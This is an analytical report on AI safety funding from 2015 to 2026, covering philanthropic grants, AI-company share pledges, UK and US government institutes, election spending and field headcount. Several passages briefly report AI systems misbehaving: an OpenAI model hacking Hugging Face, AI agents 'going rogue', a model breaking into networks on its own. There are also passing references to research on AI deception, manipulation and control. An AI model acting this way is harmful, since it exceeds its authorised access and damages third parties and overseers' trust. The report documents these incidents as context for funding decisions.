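People with the skills or money to make a large difference may not need the public to change its mind first. Similarly, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts raised their ratings of AI while the public's ratings barely moved. Wider concern could still introduce AI safety to capable people who have never heard of it, or make leaving a secure job to work on it seem less strange to their families.

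Public opinion is more likely to matter in politics, where the number of people who hold a view counts, but only once voters care enough about the issue. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that when the public considers an issue unimportant, elites and institutions mostly determine policy. They surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, and respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Even if much of the public agrees that AI is dangerous, it could still leave the decisions to companies, officials and a few foundations.

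To learn more about the few people who do act, training programmes and funders could ask each new applicant or donor when they came to expect AGI soon and what changed their mind. If most mention their own work with AI or a friend in the field, public belief probably had little to do with their decision. If many first became worried because of the news in September 2026, public belief may have mattered far more than the experiments suggest.

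## What drove the growth in philanthropic funding?

Grant records show when people gave money to AI safety and how much, which opinion polls can't. The records are patchy before 2023, and one foundation accounts for most of the money since 2025. Philanthropic funding for AI safety is on course to roughly triple from 2025 to 2026. But over the same period people came to expect AGI sooner, fortunes made in AI grew, and AI agents caused serious incidents, so the total alone can't show which of these contributed to the growth.

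### From $10 million to over $1 billion

In January 2015 Elon Musk promised the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. That July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects through a competition. Some of the money came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, recalls the foundation's early AI grants as highly speculative because the field lacked researchers and a clear strategy. One of those grants, $250,000 in 2019, went to a student side project that grew into the training programme MATS.

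Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, brought in much larger sums for a few months. In February 2022 he and his colleagues launched the FTX Future Fund, through which they hoped to give at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, to several causes including AI. By September the fund had committed about $160 million. In November FTX went bankrupt, the fund's staff resigned and its giving stopped. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks later, so the field lost one of its largest sources of money just as public interest in AI took off.

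The figures below count different things. Only Coefficient Giving's three totals form a consistent series.

| Year | Amount | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $10 million | Elon Musk | One gift for research grants |
| 2017 | $30 million | Open Philanthropy | A three-year grant to OpenAI, which mostly did capabilities research |
| 2022 | At most $120 million | All donors | Cook and Corlouer's upper limit of 3% of about $4 billion |
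| 2022 | About $160 million | FTX Future Fund | Commitments to all its causes by September |
| 2023 | $33 million | Survival and Flourishing Fund | All its grants, mostly about AI |
| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient Giving | Technical safety, security and field-building |
| 2025 | $351 million | Coefficient Giving | The same |
| 2025 | About $570 million | Funders in Manifund's bulletin | AI safety giving, partly estimated |
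| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Coefficient Giving | Technical safety, security and field-building |
| 2026 | About $1.85 billion expected | Funders in Manifund's bulletin | AI safety giving, partly estimated |

Coefficient Giving's total doubled in 2025 and should nearly triple in 2026. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Published figures for Coefficient's giving differ in amount and scope. Coefficient's $351 million for 2025 includes $157 million for technical safety research, up from $46 million the year before. Manifund puts the 2025 total at $409 million by adding up two public lists of grants, one of which also covers other catastrophic risks. For 2026, Manifund describes the $1 billion as an allocation for all catastrophic risks, but Coefficient announced it as funding for AI and counted biosecurity separately, at more than $150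 million so far.

These totals also count promised money, some of which covers several years. Redwood Research's grant of more than $70 million lasts two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is getting $68 million over three. Together they add about $138 million to the commitments for 2026 but pay for only about $58 million of work a year. If long grants make up more of the total than before, spending is rising more slowly than the totals.

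### Coefficient Giving's two reasons

In September 2026, Emily Oehlsen, who leads Coefficient Giving's grantmaking on AI safety and biosecurity, gave two main reasons for urgency. First, many experts, including Oehlsen, had come to think that transformative AI might arrive sooner than they had expected, perhaps within a few years. Second, Coefficient Giving was preparing for a possible wave of new donors, and safety organisations that grow now will be able to use that money well.

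A funder could accept either reason without the other. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 but billions of dollars of new philanthropy in 2028 should still help organisations grow now. A funder who expects AGI in three years and no new donors should also spend quickly, but mostly on work that will produce results within that time. Oehlsen thinks most of Coefficient's AI work is worth doing even if AGI is far off.

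Berger also described a change of mind in the letter Coefficient Giving published in March 2026. Berger had worked on global health for years and doubted that AI risk was as important as colleagues thought. Each year Berger half expected AI progress to slow down, but it didn't. By early 2026 Berger thought continued fast progress was most likely, though Berger acknowledged in a footnote that this kind of reasoning can also inflate financial bubbles.

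The letter gives a different explanation for much of the growth in 2025. More capable AI systems had made AI safety experiments easier to run, so the field's main shortage had shifted from ideas worth testing to money and people. Coefficient's technical team published a detailed call for proposals and made more than 200 grants. The team had also started slowly, so some of the growth was catching up. Better research opportunities would have justified more grants even if nobody's AGI timeline had changed.

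In March, Berger thought that Coefficient's AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend their time creating organisations that could grow in 2027 and 2028. Six months later, that giving was on course to nearly triple. Faster decisions account for part of the difference. Staff worked on speeding up grant approvals in the spring, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. The foundation approved $10 million for mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's new institute 12 days after the first conversation about it. Faster decisions can raise a year's total by themselves, but staff sped them up partly because of short AGI timelines.

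### Wealth or belief?

Coefficient's grants to other causes offer a rough test of whether the growth came from donors getting richer or from donors expecting AGI sooner. A richer donor can give more to every cause, while a donor who comes to expect AGI sooner should mainly give more to AI.

The foundation gave just over $1 billion to all causes in 2025 and was on track to give $2 billion in 2026, according to Semafor. Subtracting the AI portfolio leaves about $650 million in 2025 and $1 billion in 2026, a rise of roughly 50%. If AI funding had grown at the same rate, it would have reached about $540 million. It is on track to exceed $1 billion, so at least $460 million of the 2026 figure seems to have a cause specific to AI.

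That cause could be belief in short timelines, better research opportunities, or alarm about incidents. The comparison may also understate the effect of belief in short timelines, because this belief could explain some of the growth in funding for other charitable causes. A donor who expects AGI to end poverty within ten years, for example, has a good reason to buy malaria nets now. The totals are round numbers, and a small error in either would change the result by tens of millions of dollars.

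Jaan Tallinn, who has worried about AI for much longer than most donors, fits both explanations less well. Tallinn gave about as much through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026 as in 2025, when the fund's total had fallen from $41 million in 2024. Both explanations predict faster growth, since timelines shortened over those years and Tallinn probably owns a good deal of AI stock. Tallinn did open other channels in 2026. Manifund lists an offer of $10 million to a new grant round called Lightcone Commons and at least $5 million for a prize to encourage leading AI companies to inspect one another's security. Even with both, Tallinn's giving grew far less than Coefficient's.

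The collapse of FTX shows how quickly a loss of wealth can end giving. Bankman-Fried's fund stopped because the fortune behind it disappeared, which required no change in its staff's views on AI. But the collapse is weak evidence that rising wealth explains the growth in funding since 2024, because losing money can stop a donor from giving even if gaining money would not have made them give more.

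### Did incidents bring in the money?

Coefficient's AI giving doubled in 2025, and the foundation gave Redwood $36 million that November. The Hugging Face breach, which Redwood helped to investigate, didn't happen until July 2026, so it can't have caused either.

It could explain some of what came afterwards. Coefficient's record month was August. Two other grant rounds were also much larger than planned. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend $14–28 million in its main round but recommended about $63 million in September. Applications had closed in April, so a rush of alarmed applicants did not cause the increase. Lightcone Commons expected its first round to distribute $15–25 million, and by November the estimate was about $45 million. Tallinn and Moskovitz helped to finance both rounds, so the two increases are one piece of evidence about a few donors.

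Those donors had several other reasons to give more in the summer of 2026. AI was improving quickly, Coefficient had just made its process faster, and Anthropic was preparing to go public. Oehlsen did not cite the breach as a reason for the overall increase. Even if all of Redwood's new grant were a response to the breach, it would be only about 7% of Coefficient's expected total for the year.

A smaller funder linked its grants to a visible danger more directly. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) explains five grants, totaling just over $1 million, by pointing out that the risks of advanced AI are no longer hypothetical. Its main example is that Anthropic's Claude Mythos can break into computer networks on its own. The largest grant, $500,000, went to FAR.AI for tests of whether AI systems manipulate people. But the money came from a fund that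 already existed to reduce catastrophic risks, so Mythos's hacking ability may have affected what Founders Pledge funded and when, without bringing in a new donor.

### Old donors and new ones

In July 2026 the funder bulletin observed that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had long been in the field. AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly convinced donors. Manifund's November figures make it possible to check this by breaking down the expected funding increase of about $1.29 billion from 2025 to 2026.

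| Source of the increase | Amount | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $591 million | 46% |
| Nine other funds that are either long established or financed largely by existing donors | $335 million | 26% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | 19% |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | 8% |
| Jan Beckers's fund | $10 million | 1% |

On September 14, 2026, Beckers, a German technology investor, committed €50 million over three to seven years. Beckers was an existing donor who decided to give more, having co-founded the foundation behind the fund in 2023. The foundation's earlier grantees include Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had all called for more caution in developing AI two days before the commitment, but the gift was probably planned before then and may not have been a response to public alarm.

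Astralis is more likely to represent new money. It gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months, then raised more than $60 million in the first part of 2026. But its donors' identities are mostly private, so some may have supported AI safety for years through other funds. The table also counts all of Astralis's $100 million as growth, because Manifund has no figure for 2025.

The OpenAI Foundation is new to AI safety grantmaking, but its money comes from its stake in OpenAI, so its entry didn't depend on persuading a sceptic. In June 2026 it was finalising more than $130 million of grants in "AI resilience", a programme that also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. By late September it had announced $815 million of commitments across all its programmes and had paid out nearly $200 million. It is still unclear how much of the resilience money will pay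 for safety research.

The table may miss new donors who give through established organisations, because their money would appear as growth by an existing funder. Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million in 2025 from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, more than twice the amount in 2024. That total covers every cause, from AI to farm animals, and the letter does not break it down by cause. Longview also directs other people's money.

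Other sources shrank during the same years. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, paid out $5–6 million a year through 2024 but $1.2 million in 2025. It closed in August 2026. Its departing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy work, so its decline does not mean donors had lost interest. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $0.9 million and is looking for more.

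The Navigation Fund, technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, announced that it would give $20 million a year to AI safety. Manifund found no sign that it had done so, and the promise is no longer on the foundation's website. The promised annual amount was twice what Manifund expects from Beckers's fund in 2026, so counting announcements as gifts would have overstated funding.

Gifts through Manifund's own site, where anyone can contribute, are on track to reach around $8 million in 2026, up from about $5.9 million in 2025. This rapid growth could well reflect wider concern about AI, but the extra $2 million is less than Coefficient committed on an average day in August.

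Astralis and Beckers together account for about 9% of the increase, even if all their money is new. The July observation still looks right. Most of the growth came from people who already cared about AI safety and from one foundation that owns part of an AI company.

### Gifts from companies

Companies that don't build the leading models have also started to give. Mercor announced its $5 million safety fund on September 15, 2026, and Nvidia promised its $250 million of computing power on October 13. Both announcements came soon after the Hugging Face breach and the public warnings of September. The timing fits the idea that incidents bring in money, but with only two announcements in a busy year, it could easily be a coincidence.

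Nvidia's gift, if spread evenly over the five years, would be worth $50 million a year, which is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in 2025. But a chipmaker can supply computing power for less than a customer would pay. Researchers can use the computing power to train and test AI agents but not to pay salaries, so a group that is short of staff may gain very little.

Mercor's fund pays for researchers' hours, conferences, running AI models and the time of experts from Mercor's own platform. Universities, nonprofits and small start-ups in the United States or Britain can apply, except start-ups that sell AI training data. Like Nvidia, Mercor is partly giving away its own product and may gain future customers. The gifts can still help researchers, but they are weak evidence about whether anyone at either company came to expect AGI sooner.

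### How the $370 billion estimate works

Much larger sums may come from people who own shares in AI companies. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, May 2026) contains the best-known estimate, which has three steps.

1. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, worth about $220 billion at the time.
2. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company matches shares that its employees donate. With the foundation's stake, this brings the total to about $370 billion, so Anthropic's part must be roughly $150 billion.
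3. Donors spend 10% of these assets each year. That gives $37 billion, which people often round up to $40 billion.

A post on a philanthropy forum, *philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately*, put the figure at around $50 billion a year and called that fairly conservative. In a public discussion recorded in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger agreed that Ransohoff's numbers were roughly the right size, but stressed that they depend on the value of two volatile companies. Forty billion dollars is about five times the Gates Foundation's annual spending and less than a tenth of all charitable giving in the United States.

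In the same discussion, the political theorist Rob Reich was more doubtful about the 10%. Rich people have tended to give away only 1–1.5% of their wealth each year, and the law requires private foundations to pay out just 5%. Advisers also encourage newly rich AI employees to use donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money on to charities. Berger replied that these funds pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich accepted that the industry reports a similar figure, but pointed out that some accounts can pay out nothing for decades even when the average is high.

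Reich also explained how the estimate could be too low. A donor who believes that AGI will bring abundance within 10 or 20 years has little reason to save money for later, when there may be fewer problems for it to solve. The spending-rate argument therefore also applies to people who have not yet given most of their money. If donors from AI companies act on what they tell investors about the near future, they should spend much faster than earlier generations of rich people.

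### Where the share offerings stand

Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had completed its initial public offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion. At that price, the 80% that the founders had promised to donate was worth $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports a separate estimate by TechCrunch. The estimate includes about $80 billion from a 5% stake in the company set aside for the new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Employees may have pledged another $23 billion, and Anthropic would add about $53 billion by matching longer-serving employees' donated shares three to one and newer employees' one to one. The estimate doesn't list the founders' pledge separately. If that pledge does not overlap with the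 employees' pledges, the total for Anthropic is about $268 billion, well above the $150 billion implied in May.

The value of these pledges changes daily. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that Anthropic's shares fell as low as $73.85 on November 25 and rose to a record $122.18 on December 3. The founders' pledge was therefore worth about $100 billion at the low and $165 billion at the high. The difference is 35 times what philanthropists were expected to give to AI safety in all of 2026.

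Wider belief in near-term AGI can therefore increase safety funding through share prices, even if nobody new comes to care about safety. An investor who expects AGI soon but has never thought about safety may buy Anthropic shares and push up the price. A 1% rise from the offer price adds about $1.1 billion to the value of the founders' pledge, nearly twice what everyone in Manifund's bulletin gave in 2025. The higher price also makes it cheaper for Anthropic to raise money for capabilities research.

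OpenAI has not gone public. It filed confidentially for an IPO in June, and in August its finance chief told staff it would be a public company in 2027 (Financial Express, *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027*, 2026). Altman ruled out 2026, saying the company had work to do on safety and alignment (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). In November, OpenAI was reportedly still considering listing the following year (TheWrap, *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears*).

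If Altman's explanation is right, alarm about AI has delayed some of the money that might have paid for safety research. OpenAI could also afford to wait because it had raised $122 billion in March. The delay matters less to the OpenAI Foundation than to individual shareholders, since the foundation has already begun making grants. But a listing would probably make it easier to sell shares and donate the proceeds faster.

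### How much could reach safety research

Most of this money may go to causes other than AI safety research. The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund's first commitment was $200 million to study how AI affects workers. According to The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*, the fund may also support nonprofits or pay communities that lose jobs to automation, but it can't pay for lobbying or political contributions. That rule excludes some of the campaigns for AI regulation that safety donors support. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that at least one of Anthropic's founders will give to a savings programme for American children.

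Anthropic's employees may be more interested in safety. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of their money would go to AI safety research and to organisations connected with effective altruism, which also supports global health and animal welfare. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, citing the Financial Times, reports that more than 60 current and former employees have promised at least 10% of their income to charity. That is a small group compared with the company's 5,300 employees, but the share pledges show that many more want to give. The founders' promises are voluntary, and they can withdraw them.

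The amount that reaches safety research depends on how quickly donors spend and what share goes to safety. The table applies three spending rates to Ransohoff's $370 billion: the top of Reich's range for rich people's past giving, the legal minimum for private foundations, and Ransohoff's assumption. The 25% column is close to the OpenAI Foundation's plans for its first year, if Manifund's estimate of $250 million for AI safety is right. The 5% column is a more cautious guess.

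| Share of assets spent each year | Total giving | If 5% goes to safety | If 25% goes to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $5.6 billion | $0.3 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 5% | $18.5 billion | $0.9 billion | $4.6 billion |
| 10% | $37 billion | $1.9 billion | $9.3 billion |

The highest estimate is more than 30 times the lowest. Matching everything that philanthropists were expected to give to AI safety in 2026 would take a twentieth of the new donors' yearly spending if they spend 10% of their money a year, or a third if they spend 1.5%. Some of the new money would also replace existing grants, because Coefficient Giving is already spending in anticipation of these donors and may leave projects to them once they arrive.

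Very little of the money can arrive immediately. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and then they will have to choose what to support. Kumar Garg, whose organisation Renaissance Philanthropy matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that spending philanthropic money well is hard and "not an automatic step". A donor who expects AGI by 2030 and takes a year to decide would use up about a third of the time left.

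## Does public concern become government money?

Government funding probably depends more on public opinion than philanthropy does. A philanthropist can pay for research that almost nobody else cares about, but a minister must persuade colleagues who would rather spend the money on hospitals or defence, and may have to defend the choice at an election.

Public concern leads to government research funding only if politicians notice it and decide that acting on it would win votes, or at least not lose any. They then put money in a budget, and an agency hires researchers or awards grants. Congress usually has to pass two laws: one that authorises a programme, often with a limit on its cost, and an appropriations law that provides the money. A British government with a majority can do both in one Budget.

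But the sums are so small that a few persuaded officials can find the money without any public demand. Britain's AI Security Institute costs each resident less than £1 a year, and Congress gives its American counterpart about 3 cents per person. Public support would matter much more for a programme costing tens of billions.

### Britain's taskforce becomes an institute

In March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the British government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind such products. In late April it promised the taskforce £100 million. Safety was one aim, but ministers also wanted Britain to have its own AI capability and to use the technology in public services.

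ChatGPT is a more likely trigger for the taskforce than that spring's open letters, which came too late to have prompted it. About a week after the government announced the plan, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Its letter could still have influenced the size of the budget. The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction came five weeks after the government announced the £100 million budget.

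Experts and company leaders seem to have done more to turn the taskforce towards safety. In May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In June the government made Ian Hogarth the taskforce's chair. He was a technology investor who had warned in the Financial Times that April about a race to build "God-like AI". By November, when Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute. Public interest in ChatGPT probably made ministers more willing to listen, but they listened to a small group of people.

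In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed the AI Safety Institute's name to the AI Security Institute. In a statement on the UK Parliament website, he said its staff focused on serious risks with security implications, not on free speech or deciding what counts as bias.

The government then planned to cut the institute's budget. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the institute received £240 million in the government's 2025 spending plans, out of £2 billion for AI. The science and technology department, DSIT (2025), divided this into £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, down from £66 million in 2025/26, and said in a footnote that the money is to "maintain current operations". That is a 9% cut before inflation, while the department's research spending as a whole grew in real terms. Over the same four years, the main public research funder will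 put £1.6 billion into AI, nearly seven times what the institute will get, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*.

### Paying for alignment to win trust

The institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, and it also funds outside researchers through the Alignment Project, which began in the summer of 2025. By February 2026 the Alignment Project had over £27 million and had awarded its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. If those grants used all the money, they averaged about £450,000.

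Only part of this is government money. OpenAI supplied a fifth of it, and the other backers include public bodies in Canada and Australia. Manifund found no published breakdown of what each backer gave. Experts also have a good deal of influence over the project. Its advisory board includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Redwood Research's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris.

The UK government partly justified the project by citing public distrust. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and said that alignment research tackles it directly. This suggests that public distrust could lead to research funding even if nobody believes in AGI. A government that wants hospitals and businesses to use AI has a reason to fund work that makes people less afraid of it. But ministers may have used public trust to sell a project that the institute's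 researchers already wanted.

### The extra £120 million

On October 24, 2026, four days before the Budget, the government announced another £120 million for the institute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not give the period over which the money will be spent. If the institute spends it evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, its yearly budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million.

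The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the increase to that summer's security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, which had put pressure on governments to act. The article also mentions critical flaws that AI had found in PHP, a widely used programming language. But websites shut down over those flaws only two days before the announcement, when the Treasury had probably already settled the figures.

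The industry body techUK had also asked for more funding for the institute in its Budget submission, according to its *Budget Bytes* (2026). Its members sell AI and digital services, so they have an interest in customers believing that someone competent has tested the products.

The Treasury's announcement mentions public concern, but mainly concern about work. The chancellor, John Healey, said he shared "the concerns of working people", and the plans include £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs. The Treasury justified the security measures by citing cyber attacks, biological threats and the need to give investors confidence.

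Most of the security money will not go to research on keeping AI under control. Of the £415 million that techUK counts, £165 million is for using AI against biological threats and £130 million is for cyber defence. The institute's £120 million covers research, technical standards and the testing of new models. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit. The unit is the clearest sign that the summer's incidents affected the Budget, but it will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue rather than research how to prevent them.

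### America's much smaller agency

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests advanced models for the US government. Its budget did not grow between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026, even though Americans became more worried about AI. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Congress gave CAISI $10 million in each of those three years.

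The wording of the 2026 spending agreement shows that CAISI was a low priority. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill*, the agreement provides "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research, but only "up to" $10 million of that for CAISI. A loan from a government technology fund adds about $5 million this year. Even so, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

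In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously advanced H.R. 9363, a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year. The committee's published text calls it the Center for AI *Security* and Innovation. Britain made a similar change to its own institute's name in 2025.

The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. He proposed that figure in committee but withdrew it, saying it was too early to know what CAISI would need, FedScoop reports. Two people familiar with the talks told Transformer that the obstacle was a procedural rule that stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, in this case $20 million. On either account, lawmakers from both parties were willing to go higher. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on Obernolte's committee, said she would have supported the larger sum.

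Even an authorised $20 million has to compete for funding with everything else in the same spending bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $81 billion for purposes that include NASA, weather satellites and preparations for the 2030 census. CAISI's $20 million would be about one dollar in every 4,000 of that.

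In April 2026, members of the House asked appropriators to fully fund NIST's AI work. Their main argument, in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), was that the funding would help maintain the country's edge in AI. The federal government has far more money for AI that promises such an edge. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that the government made this pledge when overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027.

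More money would help CAISI recruit. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the experts it needs could easily earn more at companies. But the White House could still limit CAISI's work, even if the agency had public support and a bigger budget. In April the administration removed CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, and in June it stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of AI models.

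### Research for national security

AI Forge, the university programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), is much closer to what philanthropists mean by safety research. NSF's *AI Forge* lists three areas of work:

- interpretability, which means understanding how a model works inside
- control, which means keeping a model within limits even if it behaves badly
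- adversarial robustness, which means making a model hard to trick or attack.

The White House called for the programme's creation in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, before the incidents of 2026 (quoted in DARPA, 2026). DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) argues that companies neglect some problems that matter for national security because solving them has no immediate commercial use. A government can make that argument without mentioning AGI or public opinion.

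AI Forge may take a while to produce much research. It launched in June 2026, and by August its forum had 129 participating institutions but no open challenges or active projects, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. Its total budget is unclear, but 20 one-year awards at about $1.5 million each would cost $30 million, three times what Congress gives CAISI.

The larger bills on frontier AI (the most advanced models) mostly concern oversight. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million for CAISI and have it license the organisations that audit AI companies. By early December 2026 Congress also had three stronger proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. According to a December article in Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, all three would create a regulator, set up evaluations and let the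 government block dangerous models.

Oversight can lead to some research, because a regulator needs people to design reliable tests. It can also push companies to do more safety research themselves if they can't release a model without it. But neither would fund a university group to work on alignment problems that no current model raises.

### Safety money in the 2026 elections

People who want governments to act on AI have also spent heavily on elections. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on Democratic and Republican races in the 2026 campaign. Hashim and Irwin report that Leading the Future, a group funded by technology executives and investors who oppose strict regulation, had spent $28.4 million by mid-October. It had started with more than $100 million but reported no new donations in the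 latest quarter.

The $48 million is less than 3% of what philanthropists were expected to give to AI safety in 2026. But it is six times what Manifund expects donors to give through its website, so it could matter a lot to small organisations that depend on individual donors.

Some of the political donors, including an employee of OpenAI and one of Redwood Research, come from the same small community as the researchers. A person with $10,000 to spare has to choose between a candidate and a research group, or divide the money. Large foundations do not face this choice, because US law bars charities from paying for election campaigns. Tax law favours research, since Americans can deduct gifts to charities but not to candidates.

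There is no good evidence yet that election spending has reduced research funding, and both rose in 2026. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that Leading the Future's early fundraising had prompted his political giving. Without that threat, he might have given the money to AI safety research or another cause, or not given it at all.

Political giving could even increase research funding. If it helped raise CAISI's yearly budget from $20 million to $100 million for five years, the government would spend an extra $400 million. Campaign donors spent $48 million, so they would need to raise the chance of this increase by only 12 percentage points for the expected extra funding to match their spending. But donors told Curi they feared industry money would frighten candidates into silence, and research funding was not their main aim. Most of the candidates they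 support are more likely to campaign for rules than for research grants.

### How government money compares with philanthropy

The table converts pounds at $1.33. It assumes that the British institute spends its extra £120 million over three years.

| Funder | Yearly amount |
|---|---|
| CAISI, 2026, including the loan | $15 million |
| CAISI, if Congress provides what H.R. 9363 authorises | $20 million |
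| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 | $64 million |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026/27 plan | $80 million |
| UK AI Security Institute, with the extra money | $133 million |
| Coefficient Giving, expected in 2026 | $1 billion |
| All funders on Manifund's list, expected in 2026 | $1.85 billion |

Together, the two government institutes have about 5% as much money as the philanthropic funders. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it would give an organisation called Resolution a grant of $160 million, 16 times what Congress gives CAISI in a year. The gap used to be much smaller. The £100 million that Britain promised in 2023 was about three-quarters of what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2024.

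The comparison leaves out AI Forge, ordinary university grants and spending by other governments, so the public total is higher. Government researchers can also do work that funding alone does not make possible. The British institute tests some models before release, and Transformer reports that the institute found several of the vulnerabilities listed in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for recent models.

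### Did opinion move the budgets?

Public worry has not steadily raised government budgets. CAISI's budget did not grow between 2024 and 2026, and Britain planned a cut in 2025. Britain's two large increases followed the release of ChatGPT and the incidents of 2026, both of which ministers could see for themselves. Officials mostly justified their spending by citing national security, competition and trust in AI products.

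The clearest sign of public influence in Congress is a House caucus on AI safety, which comes with no budget. Twenty-six members, seven of them Republicans, founded it in November 2026. Smalley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that its leaders cited Americans' concerns as well as the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. One of these leaders, the Republican Nathaniel Moran, had received $200,000 in support from Leading the Future, so industry money does not always keep politicians from taking up AI safety.

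Public opinion may matter even while budgets stay flat. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer that policy often stays still for long periods and then changes in short bursts, a pattern he called "punctuated equilibria". (Bullock borrowed the idea from an employee of Coefficient Giving, Transformer's main funder.) If he is right, worry can build for years without any effect, then help a proposal pass quickly after a frightening incident. The incident might achieve much less if nobody were already worried.

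Proposals that already exist when an incident happens have an advantage. Obernolte had called for $100 million for CAISI a month before OpenAI disclosed that its model had hacked Hugging Face. The day after the disclosure, he questioned Kratsios at a House science committee hearing and cited the hack as proof that CAISI's work was urgent.

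## Do more applicants become more researchers?

More funding produces more research only if there are people to do it. In summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied for about 120 places at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. There were twice as many applicants as people working in the whole field a year earlier, according to the best public count. But organisations still say they can't find the staff they need.

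### How many people work on AI safety

The count comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (Stephen McAleese, 2025), which lists the known organisations and estimates the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each. Two half-time researchers count as one FTE.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Policy, governance and advocacy | 100 | 500 | 71% |
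| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

McAleese looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and published work, then made an intuitive guess at how many technical safety staff it had. The guesses for AI companies are probably the weakest. McAleese estimated 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, judging partly by their research agendas and publications. One reader thought Google DeepMind's team had more than 40. Companies also employ engineers who build safety measures into finished products, and these engineers may publish nothing. The count leaves out anyone who works on safety only some of the time.

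Another reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years kept rising. In 2022 McAleese thought the field had fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but the 2025 data put the number above 100. The reader estimated that if McAleese is missing people at the same rate today, the true technical total is 50–100% higher than the count, or between 900 and 1,200. McAleese replied that a change of method explains part of the increase. The new method assumes that every organisation has always been its current size, which inflates the figures for early years.

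The growth rates are less reliable than the totals, because McAleese had missed some people on the 2025 list who were already working in 2022. A curve fitted to the new data alone gives growth of 21% a year for technical staff. Much of the growth is in new organisations. Those founded since the start of 2023 employ about 240 of the 600 technical staff. A reader who compared the curve with figures for capabilities research thought capabilities research was growing by 30–40% a year.

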